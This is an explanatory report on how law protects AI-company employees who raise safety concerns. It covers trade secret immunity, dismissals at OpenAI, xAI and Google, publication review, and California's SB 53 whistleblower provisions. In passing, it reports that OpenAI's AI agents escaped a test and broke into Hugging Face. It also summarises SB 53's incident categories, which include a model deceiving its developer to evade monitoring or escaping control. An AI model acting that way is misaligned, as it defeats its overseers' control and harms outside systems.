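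A researcher who sends test results to an outside safety organisation and asks it to pass them to a regulator could argue that the word "indirectly" covers her, because the organisation is only a messenger. But if she also wants its experts to check her method, reporting a violation is no longer her sole purpose. She would be safer taking the results to a lawyer first, who can advise whether they suggest a violation, since a model can be dangerous without breaking any law.

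The immunity for disclosures to a lawyer has limits too. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee removed documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade secret claim because the employee had not yet shown that he met the immunity's conditions. An employee may therefore have to defend a lawsuit for some time before the immunity ends it. The statute also does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

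The immunity protects people from criminal and civil liability under trade secret law, but it does not bar an employer from firing them. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and does not appear to have sued him, so he needed a law against retaliation. Criminal liability for trade secret theft was also unlikely, because the crime requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. A person asking for comments on a safety plan would rarely have that intent.

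Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer staff to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. A company cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee it did not notify in either way. The penalty is mild, since the company can still seek ordinary damages and an injunction.

The memo was closer to what the law protects. California forbids employers to punish staff for reporting a suspected violation of law to someone with authority over them or with the power to fix it. Board members probably qualify, but weak security is not necessarily illegal, and nothing in Aschenbrenner's account identifies a law that he thought OpenAI was breaking. (SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, now protects some reports of catastrophic risk.)

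### Benjamin De Kraker's ranking

De Kraker worked on xAI's human data team. On 8 February 2025 he posted his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. Three OpenAI models roughly tied for first. xAI's unreleased Grok 3, marked "expected, tbd", came next, ahead of models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google.

A few days later De Kraker announced that xAI had told him to delete the post or face dismissal, and that he had resigned instead. According to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025), he said xAI's stated reason was that he had acknowledged the existence of Grok 3, which it considered confidential. He replied that xAI had already discussed the model on its official blog and that Musk had mentioned it many times. Musk commented, "That's weird", but did not make clear whether he meant the company's demand or De Kraker's decision.

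Grok 3's existence was not a secret by then. The company could have made a better argument about the ranking, because readers may assume that an employee who places an unreleased model below three competitors has seen its test results. De Kraker said he did not know where Grok 3 would rank, but outsiders had no way to check. He had also kept quiet about an unreleased feature he was working on, which he called "actual confidential information".

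The post was public, and it was not safety work. No whistleblower law protected it, because it did not report a violation. California's protections for political activity and for discussing working conditions would not normally cover a list of coding models either. Private employment is usually at will, so xAI could probably have fired him even if the post broke no promise.

A safety researcher could face the same demand. If she posts that her employer's next model needs more testing before release, she confirms the model exists, and readers may assume it has failed a test. The company could object to the post on either ground without having to say whether she was right. De Kraker's case rests on his own account, though, and xAI does not seem to have published its version.

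### The case for strict secrecy

The security breach at OpenAI shows why a company might worry about small disclosures. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details of how its technology worked from a forum where employees discussed it. According to The Star, the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI.

An employee may also not know which details matter. Suppose one researcher tells an outside friend how long a training run took, and another mentions the number of chips. Each fact may be harmless by itself, but a competitor with both can estimate how much computing power the model needed. Only the company can see both disclosures, which is a good reason not to let each employee decide alone what to share.

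Even well-intentioned outside reviewers can also be a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they write, an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. A reviewer's email account can also be easier to break into than an AI company's network.

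A company can address these concerns without relying on dismissals. Homewood and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and having them read sensitive documents in a secure room. For a short safety plan like Aschenbrenner's, a simpler system would probably be enough, with a list of approved outside readers who have signed NDAs and a named person who answers requests within a few days. Google typically reviews open-source releases that quickly.

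Without such a system, employees may not know what they can share, and the careful ones will share less than the company would allow. The company then loses feedback from outside researchers, who can find a mistake in a safety plan while it is still easy to fix and who do not depend on the company for promotion. OpenAI searched Aschenbrenner's files and objected to his document more than six months after he had written it, so he could not have relied on its silence as permission.

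### The October 2026 dismissals

Two years later, OpenAI faced a similar dispute over work it had asked an employee to do. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company brought in METR to investigate and made Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, the technical contact. It later fired Korbak, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

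News that OpenAI had dismissed three employees came out on 1 October. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI said they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not publicly specified the violations, and it says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

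The three gave their side on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three different situations:

- **Korbak** says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. In a separate post on X, which Forlini quotes, he said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.
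- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

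They also deny leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article undermined their own work.

It is hard to judge what was secret. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that included details useful to an attacker, the company had good reason to object, even if the recipient was a safety organisation. An agreement to let METR investigate one incident would not entitle METR to everything Korbak knew.

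Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, as saying that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside the company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. Bullock added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety groups, though he did not say that the firings were right.

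Korbak's best argument may therefore come from his contract. xAI's confidentiality agreement allows disclosures that the job requires, and if OpenAI's has a similar exception, he could argue that it covered his talks with METR. Even if this showed that he had not broken the agreement, OpenAI could generally still dismiss him without cause unless another law prevented it.

Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. They ask it to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, because it could cite the rule an employee had broken. An employee who wants an outside opinion on a weekend project currently has even more reason to worry than Korbak did, because talking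 to outsiders is not part of her assigned work.

### Why motive is hard to prove

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in a dispute that did not concern confidential information. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults. TechSpot (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised.

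*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the dismissal came within weeks of her objections and argues that almost no one could prove it was retaliation. The timing is suspicious but weak evidence by itself, because people who object to a launch can also face genuine complaints. A company might also act more eagerly on a genuine complaint because it already wanted the person to leave.

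Better evidence would be the date of the complaint, the messages between the people who decided to fire Beiermeister, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of the same thing. OpenAI has most of this and can reasonably refuse to publish some of it to protect the colleague who complained. If the company's standard arbitration agreement binds Beiermeister, its limits on witnesses and written questions would make the rest harder to get.

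She would also need to show that the law protected her objections. Calling a lawful product unwise is generally not enough, but Sayidali and colleagues write that she raised child-safety concerns. If she told her managers that the launch would break a child-protection law, and reasonably believed it, California law would protect that report. She could then use the timing of her dismissal and any internal messages to argue that the report contributed to it.

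## Blocked research papers: Satrajit Chatterjee's suit against Google

Satrajit Chatterjee's lawsuit against Google is based on the same California law that might help Ryan Beiermeister. Chatterjee, a research manager, wanted to publish a paper disputing Google's claims about using AI to design computer chips. Google refused permission in March 2022 and fired him soon afterwards. The paper was not about AI safety, but a researcher who wanted to dispute her employer's safety claims would need the same permission.

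### Why a critical paper needs permission

When a researcher writes up experiments she ran for her job, the company owns the paper, and the results stay confidential until the company clears them through publication review. At Google, this review is separate from approval to release code.

Companies have good reasons to review papers before publication. A paper can reveal a trade secret or prevent the company from getting a patent, since most countries refuse to patent an invention that its inventor has already published. Reviewers may also catch mistakes. But if the paper criticises the company, the company decides whether anyone can read the criticism. It may say that the methods are weak, and outsiders can't check that without seeing the paper.

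### The two chip papers

Chatterjee joined Google in 2018. His team's job included judging whether a chip design project called Morpheus could become a product. Morpheus used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to score higher. The program placed a chip's large components one at a time, and layouts with short wires and little congestion scored well. In a paper posted in April 2020, Google said the method produced "superhuman or comparable" layouts in under six hours. Jeff Dean was the paper's most senior author.

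Chatterjee gives his account under oath in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). He says Morpheus came first on 13 of 20 chip designs in an internal comparison with commercial tools. But he says those wins came from eight different versions of the program, some tuned to particular designs, while the commercial tools ran on default settings. According to him, about a third of one tool's runs failed, and the Morpheus team counted them as losses without finding out why they had failed.

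His team also tried simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that repeatedly moves and swaps components, sometimes accepting a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. In October 2020 he reported that it reliably beat reinforcement learning. A second study in March 2021 was more favorable to Morpheus. The two methods did about equally well on most designs, although annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. A member of the Morpheus team reproduced these results.

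*Nature* published a revised version of Google's paper in June 2021. Chatterjee says that it left out the unfavourable data and that Google had not put it through the usual internal review. Google and Anna Goldie, one of the two lead authors, said the changes from the earlier paper did not require a full review.

Chatterjee then wrote a reply, "Stronger Baselines", with three Google colleagues and outside scientists. They used public chip designs that researchers had relied on for almost two decades. An academic program called RePlAce produced 26% better wire length than reinforcement learning, with about 100,000 times less computation. The group asked Google for permission to publish in November 2021. Google set up a committee to consider the request, but its chair reported up to Dean, and Chatterjee says a vice president refused his request for a more independent committee. On 23 March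 2022 the committee denied permission to publish.

### The warning and the dismissal

By then Chatterjee had been complaining internally for well over a year. In November 2020 he told senior managers that it would be "highly misleading" to present Morpheus as a breakthrough to a company negotiating a $120 million cloud deal with Google. He also raised the possibility of fraud. Some colleagues accused him of undermining the project, but Eli Collins, a vice president, described him as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to a partner.

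Five months later Collins gave him a written warning. It said that he had criticised another team in an unprofessional tone, including with "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". It also accused him of calling the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies. The warning lowered his performance rating and ruled out a promotion that year.

When the committee rejected the paper, Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and to Alphabet's board. Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)* also places the dismissal in March, after the rejection. (The complaint dates it to 23 May, which must be a mistake, because he had already sued on 6 May.)

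### Google's defence

Google said it had "terminated" Chatterjee "with cause", according to TechStory, but did not publicly say what the cause was. It said that it had investigated the technical claims in Stronger Baselines and that the paper "did not meet our standards for publication". Goldie told the *New York Times* that Chatterjee had harassed her and her co-author Azalia Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied this, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*. If Google could prove harassment, it would have a reason for the dismissal even if he was right about the chips.

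Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean defended the science in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They wrote that Google had used the method, now called AlphaChip, in three more generations of its AI chips, and that with each generation the method had laid out a larger share of the chip's blocks and beaten human experts by a wider margin. They also argued that the best-known outside test had departed from their method, for example by not first training the program on earlier designs.

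This is decent evidence that AlphaChip is useful to Google, but not that it beats other software, which is what Chatterjee disputed. A comparison on public designs would help settle that, but Google did not supply one when *Communications of the ACM* asked. *Nature* put a warning on the paper in September 2023, investigated, and removed the warning a year later, when it published an addendum with more detail about the method. Google's authors say *Nature* found the fraud allegations without merit.

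The chip researcher Igor Markov argued in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that errors had substantially undermined the *Nature* paper's integrity. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*, the publisher of Markov's article has since attached an expression of concern to it while investigating its content and disclosures.

### Why he had to allege fraud

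California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who disclose information if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it shows a violation of a law or regulation. They can tell a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters for staff whose job is testing models. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal.

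Publishing a wrong result is not normally illegal, so it was not enough for Chatterjee to say that the chip paper was wrong. He had to point to someone whom it might defraud, and he named two victims in three theories:

- The cloud customer might sign a deal because it wrongly believed that Google had revolutionary technology.
- Alphabet's shareholders might pay too much for their shares because of the same belief.
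- Google had also promised shareholders high scientific standards in its AI Principles and code of conduct, and the paper broke that promise.

The first theory seems the strongest, because it concerns a particular buyer and deal. But in a June 2021 email quoted in his complaint, Chatterjee said he and his manager had already told the customer the gist of their findings. That makes it harder to argue that the customer was still at risk in 2022. It would also be hard to show that one paper on chip layout affected the share price of a company as large as Alphabet. As for the broken promise, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics was too aspirational to support a securities fraud claim.

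But Chatterjee only needs to show that his belief was reasonable, not prove fraud. His test results and Collins's support help him do that, and he points out that he is not a lawyer.

The accusation of fraud that might protect him also got him into trouble. People don't like being called frauds, and a company has to take their complaints seriously. In February 2022 Google's employee relations department told him again that the warning was for "baseless claims" of fraud and misconduct. Chatterjee says he then avoided the word "fraud" at a meeting that month, and someone complained about him anyway.

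A safety researcher in Chatterjee's position would do better to describe the problem than to accuse anyone. Suppose her company tells customers that a model passed its deception tests, but her own results show that it failed. She could send the results to her manager and the legal department and ask whether the statement is still lawful. This gives them the information that the law protects, and she does not have to guess at anyone's motives. If she writes only that the tests were badly designed, the company can more easily call it a scientific disagreement.

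### How the court ruled

Google argued in court that the dispute was an internal matter, "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips". In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung, of the Santa Clara County Superior Court, rejected this argument in a tentative ruling. He wrote that Google had assumed that personnel matters and reports of unlawful conduct were "always mutually exclusive", according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). He found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something illegal.

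The tentative ruling addressed whether the case could continue. At this stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Chung did not decide whether there was any fraud or why Google fired Chatterjee. Google had already got some other claims dismissed, and it could still contest the ruling at a hearing the next day. According to Wikipedia, the court denied Google's motion, but its sources are news reports of the tentative ruling. No final order, trial or settlement appears to be public as of December 2026.

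If the case reaches trial, Chatterjee will have to show that his reports were a contributing factor in his dismissal, though not necessarily the only one. SHRM describes this test in an article about another case. Google could still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for a legitimate reason. This defense succeeded in *Han v. Pfizer*, where the company had fired an employee for poor performance. A federal judge in California ruled for Pfizer before trial despite evidence that the employee had made protected reports, according to Proskauer.

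Even if Chatterjee wins, the court will not order Google to publish his paper. He is asking for money, including lost wages and punitive damages, and he states in the complaint that he is not claiming the refusal to publish was retaliation. Leaving out that claim was probably sensible, since a company has a strong argument that it may choose what to publish under its own name.

Devin Kim's suit against xAI, filed in the same court in June 2026, is closer to safety work than Chatterjee's. xAI dismissed him days before he was to present his safety findings to the company's leaders, according to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. The timing helps his case, but he too will need to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation of law.

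### Timnit Gebru's departure

Google had already been in a public dispute over a research paper in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, including the energy they use, the biases they pick up from web text, and the danger that people will mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She set conditions for staying and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, with immediate effect.

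Gebru says Google fired her, while Fortune (2021) reported that Google insisted she had resigned. According to Wired, Dean said that the paper was not good enough and that she and her co-authors had not followed the approval process, while Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. She had also been criticising the company's treatment of Black employees, so it is hard to say how much the paper contributed to her departure. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* includes a passage from Wired saying that it was not clear who had decided to stop the paper, or why. Dean had known about the paper for weeks and had written that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

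A group of Google researchers responded with a list of demands, including that vice president Megan Kacholia no longer manage them (Fortune (2020)). In February 2021 Google fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies.

No court ruled on any of this. But calling Gebru's departure a resignation would have mattered if she had sued, because she would first have had to prove that Google dismissed her.

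### Stricter review at DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had since made its publication review stricter and more bureaucratic. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several people that a paper was worth publishing (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)).

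Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The work on Google's models matters more here because nobody outside the company can tell that such a result exists. There can be an innocent reason for delaying the work on OpenAI's models, since security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

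If a paper about a particular model is delayed by six months, the company may have replaced the model by the time the paper comes out. It is unclear whether DeepMind counts safety papers as strategic.

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left the company in October 2024 partly so that he could publish more freely. He thought some publishing limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's, but said "for me the constraints have become too much". In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economics team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company.

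OpenAI disputed that account and said it had widened the scope of its economic research. Jason Kwon, by then its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was the one putting AI into the world. Some of this is a reasonable disagreement about what a company's research team is for. Still, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI has published few alarming findings because it made few or because it held them back. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind seems to have published its current review rules.

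### Can a researcher leave and publish?

A company can answer that employees are free to leave. Brundage left and now writes what he likes, and Cunningham went to METR. A former employee may use published papers, public code and data, and her general skill, including what she has learned about designing a fair test. She may not use the company's unpublished data, its internal results or the draft she wrote there.

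Gebru's paper came out in March 2021, three months after she left. It was mostly a review of published research, and some of its authors had never worked for Google, so Google could claim little of it as secret.

Much of the criticism in *Stronger Baselines* reached the public without Chatterjee's help. A team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method from the published description and code and tested it on public chip designs. Its first results appeared in February 2023, less than a year after Chatterjee lost his job. The team later repeated the tests to answer Google's objections and published the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which it has since revised. On the three designs that Wikipedia lists, the rebuilt method needed between 9% and 44% more wire than a commercial tool.

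But the San Diego team could not check the main results in the *Nature* paper, which came from Google's own chips, because Google has not released the designs. Chatterjee had seen internal comparisons on 20 of them, but he could not have published those comparisons after leaving. Someone took a serious risk by leaking an old draft of Stronger Baselines after his dismissal. Chatterjee says it was not him.

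The limits would be tighter for a safety researcher at a leading AI company. She could resign, pay for access and retest a model the company already sells. But she could not test an unreleased model from outside, and a warning about it based on what she saw at work would disclose internal results.

Taking the data with her could be a crime as well as a breach of contract. *Ex-Google Employee Found Guilty For AI Trade Secret Theft* (Mealey's, February 2026) reports that a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. A judge later threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (*Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Law360). A researcher who copied test results to warn the public would probably lack the intent that the crime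 requires, but Google could still sue her over the files.

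## California's whistleblower law for AI staff (SB 53)

A researcher with alarming test results is safer reporting them than publishing them. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI employees who report a catastrophic risk to the government or within their company, even if nobody has broken a law. Section 1102.5, the older provision that Satrajit Chatterjee relied on, protects only reports of suspected legal violations.

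The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, mostly concerns what companies must publish about their safety practices (*Senate Bill No. 53*, California Legislature, 2025). A short part of it adds the new protection for employees to the Labor Code, as sections 1107 to 1107.2.

### Who the law covers

The law binds "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year are classed as large and have extra duties. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now, because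 companies have kept training bigger models.

Only some employees of these companies get the full protection. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death, injury or property loss.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
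3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The law almost certainly covers an evaluator who checks whether models can help people make weapons, but its coverage of other roles is less clear. LawAI points out that a broad reading could include anyone in information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading could cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The law excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models, and its definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees.

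### What they can report

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

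- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from:

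- information that people can already get in a similar form elsewhere
- lawful activity of the federal government
- harm involving other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it

These thresholds are high, but the disaster does not have to be likely. This makes the law better suited to warnings about AI than the UK test, which requires the danger to be probable. A 5% chance of an attack with thousands of victims could well count as a "material" risk, though a court might disagree.

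The employee sections also apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, even one trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. A covered employee could therefore report a danger from a small model whose weights the company plans to release for free.

Violations of SB 53 may be easier to report because they have no casualty threshold. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If a large developer commits in its framework to test for bioweapons risk before each release and then skips the test, an employee can report that without estimating how many people might die.

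### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem. She does not have to tell the company first, and she can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, both note that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The answer probably makes little difference. The law requires the Attorney General to send annual reports to the state legislature, which suggests it means California's, and the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway.

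A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents such a report. Because the ban covers enforcement, it should also apply to confidentiality agreements that staff signed before 2026. The developer also may not retaliate against an employee for making such a report. It must tell covered employees about these rights by displaying a notice at work or sending each of them one every year.

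Large developers must also provide an **anonymous internal channel**. They must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except for anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent his memo about weak security to OpenAI board members himself, and then received a warning. If an employee raised a similar concern through this channel now, the company would have to show it to the board.

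LawAI warns that a company may be able to work out who made a report, especially if few people can use the channel, and the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore be identified and fired, and have no claim under SB 53.

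### What an employee can win

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. As in Chatterjee's case, once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that its actions were justified.

She can also ask for a temporary court order, which might return her to her job long before a trial. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from reporting. The order stays in force while the company appeals. OpenAI's staff should be able to use this remedy too, because their arbitration agreement lets either side ask a court for a temporary injunction.

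Luskin objects that the law leaves arbitration agreements in place and does not spell out back pay or damages. LawAI adds that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies to failures such as false statements and missing incident reports, but not to retaliation. An employee's lawsuit is probably a bigger deterrent than the fine.

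### Four ways to raise the same danger

Suppose tests at a frontier developer in San Francisco suggest that its next model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and managers plan to release the model anyway.

SB 53 protects a safety evaluator who reports this to the Attorney General. Her test results give her reasonable cause, and the company cannot use a confidentiality clause to stop her from handing them over. It also cannot use a non-disparagement clause to stop her from telling the Attorney General that the release is reckless. Both clauses still apply to everything else, so she should leave out secrets unrelated to the danger, such as the design of the company's chips.

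Trade secret law is a separate problem because the federal immunity for reports to officials covers only suspected violations of law, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal. A trade secret suit over her report would probably count as retaliation under SB 53, but she would be safer if she could also point to a violation, such as a misleading public statement about the model.

Her report is exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. But LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken a law, so the report might not delay the release.

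If **an engineer outside the safety team makes the same report**, SB 53 probably does not protect her. Section 1102.5 still can if she reasonably believes that the company has broken a law, including SB 53. For example, the company may have broken the law by announcing that its tests found no such danger. Section 1102.5 also bars company policies that prevent these reports, and a standard confidentiality agreement probably counts as such a policy. If she can point only to the danger, and not to a broken law, the company could enforce her confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses in full.

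The engineer could argue that she is a covered employee, particularly if her job includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. She could also show the evidence to a colleague on the safety team, who could report it if it gave the colleague reasonable cause. But there seems to be little reason for the public to depend on a colleague's report when the engineer has the same evidence and wants to tell the same official.

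If **the evaluator publishes an essay about the danger**, SB 53 does not protect her as it did when she went to the Attorney General. The public is not on the law's list of recipients, although Luskin describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public". LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The company can therefore enforce the confidentiality clause if she describes the test results. SB 53 also does not limit the non-disparagement clause, even if she uses only public facts, but the other California rules described earlier might.

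Reporting to the Attorney General first would not stop the company from firing her for the essay, though it still could not punish her for the report. If she sued, the company would have to prove that it would have fired her for the essay alone, which would be fairly easy if the essay revealed confidential results.

If the evaluator releases a tool that exposes the flaw, she also has an ownership problem. Suppose the tool is a program that generates prompts and measures how often the model gives dangerous instructions. If she wrote it as part of her job, the company owns the code. SB 53 does not mention copyright or inventions and leaves her invention assignment clause unchanged, so the company would probably also have a claim to a tool she wrote on a weekend.

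She could probably give the Attorney General a copy as evidence, since the law protects disclosing "information" and does not limit its form. The confidentiality clause could not stop her from doing that, but the company would still own the code. If she put it online, the company could demand its removal, sue her and dismiss her.

### Why the law has this scope

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). SB 53's findings repeat several of the report's principles. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues observed that many whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct. A company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so they suggested that lawmakers consider covering more than illegal conduct. SB 53 does this by protecting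 reports of danger, and it also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework.

Bommasani and colleagues thought that protecting contractors would make companies more accountable but also raise their costs, because they might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. An earlier version of the bill would have protected contractors, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not protect them.

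The study does not explain why the law leaves out most ordinary employees, though it notes that most existing whistleblower protections cover everyone in an organisation. One argument for the narrower rule, from LawAI, is that people responsible for these risks can judge them best and will make better-informed reports. That justifies taking their reports especially seriously, but it is a weak reason to let a company fire an engineer for reporting, since the Attorney General can disregard a poor report.

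Bommasani and colleagues deliberately avoided how whistleblower protections should interact with NDAs. Their study therefore does not explain SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent reports, the part of the law that matters most for the clauses AI staff sign.

### Is it too narrow, or too much of a burden?

Luskin calls the law's definitions unprecedented. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, has no monetary threshold for protection from retaliation. LawAI adds that the definitions seem to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, or of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The law also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however large, although a criminal with a capable model could do enormous damage.

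Luskin also criticises the exclusion of lawful federal activity, pointing out that nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people. The exclusion would make it hard to use SB 53 for concerns like Alexander Turner's about the Pentagon's lawful uses of Google's AI.

She overstates the requirement when she writes that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material. They need only reasonable cause to believe it is. She also gives little attention to reports of violations, which have no threshold. But she is right that high thresholds can discourage people from reporting. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did not appear to cause anywhere near $1 billion in damage. An employee could argue that the break-in showed a material risk of a far larger attack, but would be risking her job on that argument.

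Some industry groups objected to the bill for other reasons. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted changes, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic supported it. These were positions on the whole bill, so they are weak evidence of what each organization thought of the whistleblower part.

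Gray and Noveroske, lawyers who advise companies, warn that employee lawsuits under the law can be costly, partly because the company bears a heavy burden of proof. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls early compliance planning essential. But the everyday duties seem modest for a company that can afford to train such a model. Companies have a better complaint about the vague definition of a covered employee, since they have to know whom to notify, though they can avoid most of that problem by sending the notice to everyone.

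### Illinois and New York

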